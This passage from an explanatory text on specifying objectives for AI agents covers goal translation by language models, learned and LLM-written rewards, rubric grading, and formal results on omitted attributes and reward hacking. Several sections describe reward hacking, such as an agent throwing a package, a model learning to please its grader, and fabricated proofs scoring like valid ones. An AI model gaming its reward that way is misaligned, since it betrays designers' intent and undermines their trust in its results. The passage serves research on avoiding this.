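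Some requests cannot be translated, such as "deliver the china unbroken" when the state does not record breakage. A model that returns "china at desk" has silently dropped the requirement that the china stay intact. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 requests, half of which the given domain could not express. Employees of a video game testing company wrote the requests, and most of them had no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92–96% of the requests correctly, but each wrote a goal for 2 to 4 of the 45 that could not be expressed. Such errors were much more common with an earlier prompt. The researchers reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express, and also told the models how to report this.

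### From a request to a temporal formula

Route conditions are harder to translate than lists of facts. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% correct on a single try, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%.

The hardest requirement was short. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. The parcel robot's version would be "the robot may enter the side room except during a fire alarm". The typical mistake was to write the equivalent of

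G(¬alarm → may enter)

This formula permits entry when there is no alarm, but doesn't forbid it during one. The designer also needs G(alarm → ¬may enter). Four of the six models never translated the override rule correctly in five tries. They also did badly on a rule that the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

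Success also falls as formulas become more complex. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas, most of them randomly generated, each described in English. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula 68% of the time and GPT-5.5 63%. Random formulas are stranger than most real requirements, so a designer with a short request can expect better results. But when the researchers rephrased the descriptions as instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7's success rate was 48%.

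Their system translates the finished formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it before computing any behaviour. Fixed grammatical rules produce this English, so a language model can't hide a mistake in the formula. Users may still confirm a formula that doesn't mean what they think, because the rules translate the "until" operator as "x holds until y holds", which is easy to misread in the way described earlier.

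### Reward code written by a model

Language models can also write reward functions as program code. The best-known early system, *Eureka* (2023), takes a description of the task, the simulator's source code and a *fitness function*, which scores the trained agent's behaviour. A language model writes several reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each. The system then gives the model the reward function whose agent scored highest, along with training statistics, and prompts the model to improve it. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, by an average of 52%.

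*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but does not define good performance, so somebody still has to write the fitness function. Eureka's achievement is therefore closer to reward shaping than to specifying an objective.

An incomplete fitness function therefore causes the same problem as an incomplete reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Trained on Eureka's reward, the humanoid learned to throw the package, because the measure of success recorded only whether the package arrived.

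Their own system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. A model that can interpret video scores each trained agent from 0 to 1 on every subtask, describes what went wrong, and uses these notes to revise the reward code. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. The evidence that they followed instructions better comes from another model, GPT-4.1, which also judged videos and so can miss the same things as the human raters described earlier.

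*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats reward writing as debugging. In one of its grid worlds, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Without shaping, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time. A language model's first attempt at a reward often failed, either because the agent could collect bonuses without finishing the task or because the code misread the simulator's data. The researchers trained an agent briefly, looked for warning signs such as a high return with few successes, and sent the results back to the language model. After up to three rounds of this, the success rate was 97.6%.

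The feedback may matter less than this result suggests. Much of the improvement remained when the model received only a fixed list of common failures. When the first prompts were equally informative, refinement showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons (three models on two tasks) after correction for multiple tests. Generating four rewards and keeping the best was also competitive. A designer could therefore start with two simpler steps, warning the model about repeated bonuses and asking it for several candidates. None of these rewards had to follow the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

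### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who can't write a reward function can often say which of two behaviours they prefer. A learner can use their choices to estimate one, which a reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots.

To get from choices to numbers, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory X to trajectory Y is

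P(X preferred to Y) = e^(βG(X)) / (e^(βG(X)) + e^(βG(Y)))

G is the return of a trajectory, and β measures how consistently people choose the trajectory with the higher return. They choose at random if β is 0 and almost always choose that trajectory if β is very large.

Suppose people watch two videos of the parcel robot. In one it takes the short route and crosses the wet patch without falling, and in the other it takes the dry route. Both videos end in a delivery, each move subtracts 1 point, and β is 1. The learner has to estimate w, the extra penalty for stepping on the wet patch. Excluding the delivery points, which are the same in both videos, the return is −6 − w for the short route and −10 for the dry route.

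If 73% of people choose the dry route, its return must be 1 point higher, because e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. So w − 4 = 1, and the penalty for a wet step is 5 points.

The answer depends on β. If β were 0.5, the same choices would imply a difference of 2 points and a penalty of 6. The designer can estimate β by also asking people to compare a dry delivery in 10 moves with one in 12, because those two differ by a known 2 points.

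The reward function is usually a neural network. The learner adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logarithmic score described earlier. Some newer methods skip the separate reward function and train the policy directly on the choices, but they rely on the same kind of model of how people choose.

### What the method assumes

The Bradley–Terry model requires choices to fit a single scale. If 73% of people prefer route 1 to route 2, and 73% prefer route 2 to route 3, then 88% should prefer route 1 to route 3. A designer can test this prediction, and circular preferences would contradict it.

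As Subramani and colleagues point out, many methods also assume that the objective is a Markov reward. If that assumption is wrong, more data can't correct it. In the earlier example, a robot should vacuum one room and mop the other. Suppose people compare each acceptable combination with each unacceptable one equally often, and always choose the acceptable one. The Markov reward that best fits their choices gives all four combinations the same return, so it predicts that people are equally likely to choose either option in every comparison.

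Another assumption is that people judge only what they saw. In the wet-patch example, nobody saw the robot fall, but many may have chosen the dry route because the robot could have fallen on the wet one. The learner attributes their caution to the wet step itself. If people were weighing a 10% risk of a 50-point accident, the penalty of 5 is right for this robot. If better tyres cut the risk to 1%, the penalty should be 0.5, but the learned reward would still subtract 5.

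The *regret model* assumes instead that people judge each action by comparing it with the best one available, taking into account what might happen afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that this model still leaves out people's beliefs about the agent. In their example, a car can take a fast road along a cliff or a slow road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but not for one that might swerve. Someone who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff.

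They tested the effect of wrong beliefs about the agent's randomness on a small simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent took random actions a fixed share of the time. The labels came from a program that assumed a certain level of randomness. For an agent with no randomness, labels based on the correct assumption led to an average return of 7.9, while labels that assumed 50% randomness led to 3.5. For an agent that was random half the time, the correct assumption led to −7.4, while assuming no randomness led to −8.5. The correct assumption was usually best, but at 10% randomness, labels that assumed no randomness did better.

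They also showed people videos of a simulated car before asking them to compare safe and fast driving. People who saw it crash chose the safer option more often than people who saw it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The evidence is modest because the analysis covered only 138 of 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

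Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of what the agent currently does. This should lead to better training, but the labels then combine what people want with how they predict the agent will behave. A designer who later reuses them to train a more capable agent may make it needlessly timid.

People can also be wrong about what they saw. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. The learner would then conclude that people value grasping the ball rather than placing the hand in front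 of it.

In Lang and Forré's theory, a trajectory's value is a weighted sum of features that people care about. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, such as "did a different job in each room", so the objective need not be a sum of Markov rewards. Some ambiguity may remain. If evaluators always believe that a delivered parcel is also undamaged, a rating of 20 could mean 20 points for delivery and 0 for the parcel's condition, or 5 for delivery and 15 for condition. The method also requires a model of the evaluators' beliefs, which nobody can write down exactly. They suggest building an approximate model from a large AI model, but their work is theoretical.

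### Choosing what to ask people

Besides making comparisons, a person can give feedback by demonstrating the task, correcting a trajectory or pressing an emergency stop. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these as evidence that one trajectory is at least as good as another, then measures how many possible rewards remain consistent with that evidence.

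With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because a demonstrated action is evidence against every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate. This suggests starting with a few demonstrations and then using comparisons for the details, though the analysis assumes that people choose without error and that the designer already knows which features matter.

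Even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If every wet floor in the training building is also dark, comparisons made there cannot show whether people dislike water or darkness. Larian and colleagues therefore first choose several environments that separate such explanations, then choose the questions. With the same amount of feedback, the resulting rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than rewards from evenly spread questions.

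### Rubrics as rewards

For some tasks, the designer can describe a good result but can't write a program that recognises it. They can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria in plain language with points for each. A language model grades every output against the rubric, and the total points become the reward.

Suppose an assistant writes to people whose parcels are late. The rubric gives 5 points for the parcel's correct location, 3 for explaining what happens next and 1 for politeness, and subtracts 6 for a promise that the delivery log doesn't support. A message that does all four scores 3, while one that only gives the location politely scores 6, so the assistant learns to avoid false promises. If the penalty were 2 points, the first message would score 7, and the assistant would learn to make false promises.

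With a rubric, the designer therefore still has the familiar problem of setting numbers. Averages need the same care. RDA selects reward functions by their average score over all subtasks. An agent that did the first three parts of the package task perfectly and then threw the package could score (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, beating an agent that did all four parts passably, at 0.7 each. If gentleness is essential, it should be a condition for getting any points.

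The grader is another source of error. GPT-4.1-mini agreed poorly with human reviewers on planning problems, which shows that a model can misjudge even a fairly precise text. A model in training may also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. It is safer to have ordinary code check the criteria that have definite answers, such as whether a date matches the log, and leave only the rest to the grader.

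### Objectives that stay in prose

Developers of general-purpose assistants can't list every task in advance, so they also describe the behaviour they want in prose. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document that it reorganised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

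Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but they don't cover all of it. The delivery robot that was told to take all of the trash to the garbage can should therefore leave the furniture alone.

A goal written in prose can include the reason for it. A capable reader who is told that a courier will collect parcel A at five can work out what to do if the courier has already left. OpenAI is exploring training methods that would use this advantage by teaching models why its principles matter.

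Prose can also state exceptions and priorities without defining every case. Formal languages can express both, but only for conditions that the designer has listed and the state includes. "Don't block the corridor unless somebody needs help" covers emergencies that nobody has thought of. "Safety normally comes before speed" gives safety priority without ruling out all movement because of a one-in-a-billion risk.

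An objective written in ordinary language no longer has a fixed meaning that a program can check. A program can determine whether a trajectory satisfies "never on the wet patch", but whether a reply shows care is a matter of judgement, and two careful readers may disagree. The same sentence can also lead to different behaviour after a model update.

Errors are also harder to locate when a model acts directly on prose. If the model instead translates the request into a planning goal, the designer can read that goal before the robot moves. Without the translation, if the robot blocks the corridor, the designer can't easily tell whether the model misinterpreted the rule or interpreted it correctly but didn't follow it.

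## Checking a specification and finding what it leaves out

A specification can cause harm through what it omits, even if the designer wants everything in it. If the designer specifies only that parcel A should be at the desk, the robot may knock over a vase on the way. Rereading the specification is a poor way to find such an omission, because every line is correct.

### When an omission does harm

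Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective includes only some of the things its designer values. A state has L attributes, and the designer wants more of each, but the objective depends on only J < L of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

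They prove that if the agent keeps raising its score on the objective until it settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute the objective names, and score better.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a two-attribute example that we can apply to the parcel robot's office. Let x be the promptness of deliveries and y the quiet in the corridors, and suppose a state is worth x + y. Each extra point of either uses twice as much of the shared resources as the point before, and the limit is

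2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The objective names only promptness, so the robot raises x as far as it can.

| State | Promptness | Quiet | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A poor start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| The robot's final state, if quiet can't go below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| The robot's final state, if quiet can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The robot makes the office worse off from the good start. From the poor start, it makes the office slightly better off, even though no quiet is left. In the last row, the robot makes a bad trade, giving up 10 points of quiet for 0.07 points of promptness.

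Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit under a certain condition. For every level of worth, the states within the resource limit that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, any incomplete objective eventually takes the designer below any given level, however low, provided that an unnamed attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the condition. If returns don't diminish, an omission can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and a state is worth x + 2y. An objective that names only y then does no damage, because giving up x for y is always a good trade.

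Neth objects that the condition excludes every designer for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. Meeting the condition also doesn't imply that the robot will leave things worse than they are today, as the poor start illustrates. Neth's replacement, which is easier to check, requires that some attribute the objective omits be above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the present one. The designer of the office robot could ask whether an office with no quiet at all would be worse than today's, however prompt the deliveries. If so, the objective will eventually do harm, though the theorem doesn't establish how soon.

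Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot can hold every unnamed attribute at its present level, the harm disappears, because any gain in the objective is then a real gain. The designer can also keep revising the objective so that it always names the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Neth points out that both remedies require somebody to measure the unnamed attributes. Often the designer left them out because they are hard to measure. A more modest policy is to watch whether things are getting better or worse overall and switch the robot off when they get worse, but this requires a working off switch.

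Including every attribute in the objective doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet may serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. In the office, the objective 19x + y includes quiet but is highest at a promptness of 4.25 and a quiet of 0, just like the objective that omits quiet. The paper proves that for every point where no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective that rewards every attribute leads the agent there, or arbitrarily close. The proof doesn't show that designers are likely to write such an objective.

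### Whether any imperfect reward is safe

A *proxy reward* is a reward function that stands in for the designer's true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a pair of reward functions *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. By switching between those policies, an agent can then raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward.

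In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is safe if rooms can't be partly cleaned, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

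Giving rooms the wrong values can matter as much as leaving a room out. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point per room. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot may act at random. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen ranks a policy of cleaning only the attic, half the time, above one of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time, although the first has a true value of 0.5 and the second 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly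 the best on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

They state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which excludes lists whose policies differ along only one dimension in how often they take each action in each state. It also extends the argument to wrong models of the environment. Over a large enough set of policies, any such model that changes how the policies rank must reverse the order of some pair, unless it makes every policy look equally good. For finite lists, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe wrong model.

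These results set a very strict standard, because a proxy fails if it reverses the order of just one pair of policies, even if no training run would ever encounter the two. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a looser definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

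Suppose the parcel robot's reference policy is the dry route, worth 10 points, and the proxy omits the penalty for a fall. The robot then picks the short route. If the true penalty for a fall is 100 points, that route is worth 12 − 10 = 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the true penalty is 10, the route is worth 11, and the same omission does no harm. This definition is the more useful one for someone deciding whether to deploy a robot, but applying it requires an estimate of the true penalty.

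Rewarding something extra can do as much damage as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which reaching the goal earns a large reward, followed by a long wait with no reward. If the designer also gives a twentieth of that large reward for each step spent at a halfway point, the best policy is to stay there.

### What an omission means in each form

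Suppose a vase stands in the corridor and the specification doesn't mention it.

| Form | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Goal test | A final state passes whether or not the vase is broken |
| Planning goal | A plan may change any fact about the vase |
| Query: "Is the corridor clear?" | If nobody logged the vase, the answer is "yes" in a closed world and "unknown" in an open one |
| Reward function | Breaking the vase has a price of 0 |

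A robot can have an incentive to break the vase even when the penalty for breaking it is 0. If going through the vase saves one move, and each move subtracts a point, the robot gains a point by breaking it. *OptArgus* (2026), which classifies errors in optimisation models, gives the example of a staffing plan that omits the cost of dismissing workers. Because layoffs are free in the model, the solver may produce a plan that repeatedly fires and rehires people to adjust capacity.

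A specification that leaves something out can also fail to distinguish good work from bad. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a flawed score may rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Training then tends to favour whichever is easier to produce.

### Changing no more than necessary

In planning, the designer can protect facts without listing the ones that matter. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a *side effect* as any fact whose truth a plan changes although the goal doesn't specify the change. They look for a plan with as few side effects as possible.

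The method turns limiting side effects into a planning problem with soft goals. The original goal stays hard, meaning a plan must achieve it, and every action has zero cost. A plan earns 1 point for each fact that is true at both the start and the end. It also earns 1 point for each fact that is false at both, if the goal doesn't require that fact. The plan with the most points has the fewest side effects, and a designer can find it with an ordinary planner by using Keyder and Geffner's translation of soft goals into costs.

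Suppose the robot starts in the hall holding parcel A. A plan that breaks the vase and stops at the desk has four side effects: the robot isn't in the hall, it is at the desk, it no longer holds A, and the vase isn't intact. A plan that goes round the vase, delivers A and returns to the hall has only one side effect. The robot no longer holds A, because it can't deliver A without letting go of it.

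The robot returns to the hall because the objective doesn't penalize moves. It would also make a thousand extra moves to preserve one trivial fact, so most designers would want to add a small penalty per move.

Counting changed facts is a crude measure of damage. Suppose a chair blocks the way around the vase, and the robot can push the chair but can't pull it back. Pushing the chair changes two facts, its old location and its new one, while breaking the vase changes only one, so the planner breaks the vase. A designer can give the vase more weight, but only if they think of the vase first.

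The method also compares only the first and last states, so a robot that leaves the front door open during a shopping trip and locks it on returning counts as having no side effect on the door. Klassen and McIlraith define a version that adds up the changes in every state along the way, but leave computing it to later work. In a building with other people, a robot that minimised change might also undo what they had done. This problem doesn't arise in classical planning because nobody else acts.

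One suggestion for shared buildings is to protect what others can do after the system acts. In one example, a truck leaks oil on every cell it crosses, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck must clean four cells to keep all three goals possible. If it can clean only three, the best plan keeps two goals possible. With this approach, the designer has to list what others might want instead of listing valuable objects.

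None of these versions can protect something the state doesn't record, and a designer who forgot the vase when writing the goal may well have forgotten it when choosing which facts the state should include.

### Look for solutions you would reject

The most direct check is to have the solver produce solutions and look for bad ones. For a plan, the designer can print the side effects, as defined above. The list is usually short, so the designer can go through it and ask whether anyone would mind each one.

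The designer can also search for a particular disaster by adding it to the goal. If a planner finds a plan for {A at desk, vase broken}, the specification permits the disaster. The designer should then compare that plan's cost with the cost of the best harmless plan, because the solver will return the disastrous plan if its cost is lower. The same method works for a temporal formula. To test whether a formula keeps the robot dry, the designer asks for a trajectory that satisfies the formula and crosses the wet patch. Searching for disasters guards against stopping at the first good plan, as Siu and colleagues' participants may have done.

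A designer checking a reward function should examine the behaviours it ranks highest, because a random sample can miss the problem. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. The designer values three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An objective that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is correct for 75% of the settings, yet an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. With 30 switches there are about a billion settings, and one wrong value could still determine which setting the agent chooses.

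### Test whether doing nothing succeeds

Next, the designer should test the specification on an agent that does nothing. An empty plan shouldn't reach the goal, and a robot that stays in the hall, or ends the episode immediately, shouldn't earn a higher return than one that delivers the parcel.

Conditional rules need a further test because the situation they cover may never arise in the model. For example, the earlier rule about reaching the charger applies only when the battery falls below 20%. If the designer forgot to make moves use up charge, the battery stays full in the model and every plan obeys the rule. The designer can check for this by giving the planner the goal "the battery is below 20%". If no plan can reach that goal, the rule has no effect.

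Designers can also check a specification by deleting one condition at a time and rerunning the solver. If the solution doesn't change, the condition may be redundant, or the designer may have written it too weakly to rule anything out.

### Compare rankings with a person's

A designer who can't judge a reward function from its numbers can judge what it prefers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns this into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some trajectories, or mixtures of trajectories with given probabilities, and a program ranks the same ones by expected return. The score is

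(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

In the paper's example, a safe drive returns 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This risky car ranks above the parked one under the reward, but a sensible person would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

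The score doesn't require a true reward to compare with. Positive rescaling and potential-based shaping don't change it for trajectories with the same starting conditions.

The researchers tested whether the score is useful by asking 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst task described earlier. Everyone could consult an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

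| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The same, with the score | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with the score and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Choosing at random would have given 50%. Both improvements over the first row were statistically significant, for the choices and for the workload. Participants also tended to decide faster with the score, but that difference wasn't significant after correction. The decision times also exclude the time spent ranking the trajectories.

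The study probably makes the method look better than it is. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better. A real expert would be less consistent and might disagree with the measure. Participants also chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own.

The score also depends on which trajectories are sampled. If none of them includes a broken vase, a reward that ignores vases can still score a perfect 1. The researchers recommend including very different behaviours, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In this small task, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

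### Try a second environment

A specification that works in one building may depend on something that happens to be true there. The designer should therefore test it, unchanged, in a building that differs in ways the system might encounter in real use, such as having stairs, rugs or people in the corridor.

Choosing that second building is difficult because a designer who forgot about stairs may not think to test for them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new environments while the designer is still writing the reward. The program treats each draft as reliable only in the environments tested so far, and it chooses new environments based on what the designer's next revision would reveal about the intended reward.

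A single reward that works in every environment can be hard to write. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then infers a single true reward that would explain the separate ones.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Both methods build on an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of success, and interpret that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

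Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. For a given true reward, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

e^(βV)

V is the true expected return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely, given the written one.

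Suppose a robot encounters a rug that its reward function doesn't mention. The written reward gives 20 points for delivery and subtracts 1 for each move. Crossing the rug takes 6 moves and going round it takes 10, so the two routes earn 14 and 10 points. The robot initially treats two possibilities as equally likely: either crossing does no damage and deserves no extra penalty, or it ruins the rug and the true reward is 100 points lower than the written one.

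If the training building had no rugs, the designer had no reason to mention them. The written reward would have worked equally well under either possibility, so the probability of a ruined rug stays at 50%. A cautious robot goes round, because the worst case for going round is 10 and the worst case for crossing is −86.

Suppose the training building had the same rug on the same shortcut. A designer who cared about the rug would have noticed the robot driving over it. If β is 0.1 and the only candidates are a reward with the 100-point penalty and one without it, the probability that the rug matters falls to about 0.01%, so the robot can cross. An omission is therefore informative only if the designer had a reason to mention what was left out.

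Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target over dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava, while one that combines inverse reward design with cautious planning goes round it. In some versions, the cautious robot avoids the lava even though the designer never built a lava detector. In another test, two sensors that always agreed in training now disagree, and the robot heads for the target that both recognise.

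Because of this caution, a robot in a very unfamiliar building may treat every route as risky. The method also needs an accurate record of which environments the designer considered. If the record includes a building with rugs, but nobody ever watched the robot cross them, the robot will wrongly infer that rugs don't matter.

### When the designer has the wrong robot in mind

Inverse reward design allows for a designer who overlooked part of the world. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies designers who can also be wrong about what the robot can do or how its actions turn out. The designer has expectations about the robot's behaviour and writes a reward that would meet them in their own mental model of the task, but the robot maximises that reward in a different model.

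Suppose the designer wants the parcel robot to stay dry and believes that it falls on 10% of wet crossings. The penalty needed for a fall is then 20 points, so the designer's penalty of 50 seems more than enough. But the robot has new tyres and falls on only 1% of wet crossings, which raises the penalty needed to 380 points. The robot therefore drives through the water, even though the designer's arithmetic was correct.

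Here a larger penalty would satisfy the designer in both models, but *Expectation Alignment* proves that sometimes no reward can. For instance, the designer may expect a delivery that avoids the side room, unaware that builders have walled off the only other route. The paper concludes that it then makes no sense to speak of one true reward for both models.

A designer can make these mismatches easier to find by writing the expectations next to the reward as conditions, such as "never in the side room" or "falls on at most 1% of trips". A program can then test whether the policy the robot computes meets each condition. A program is also safer than a person for checking the second condition, because people are bad at judging probabilities.
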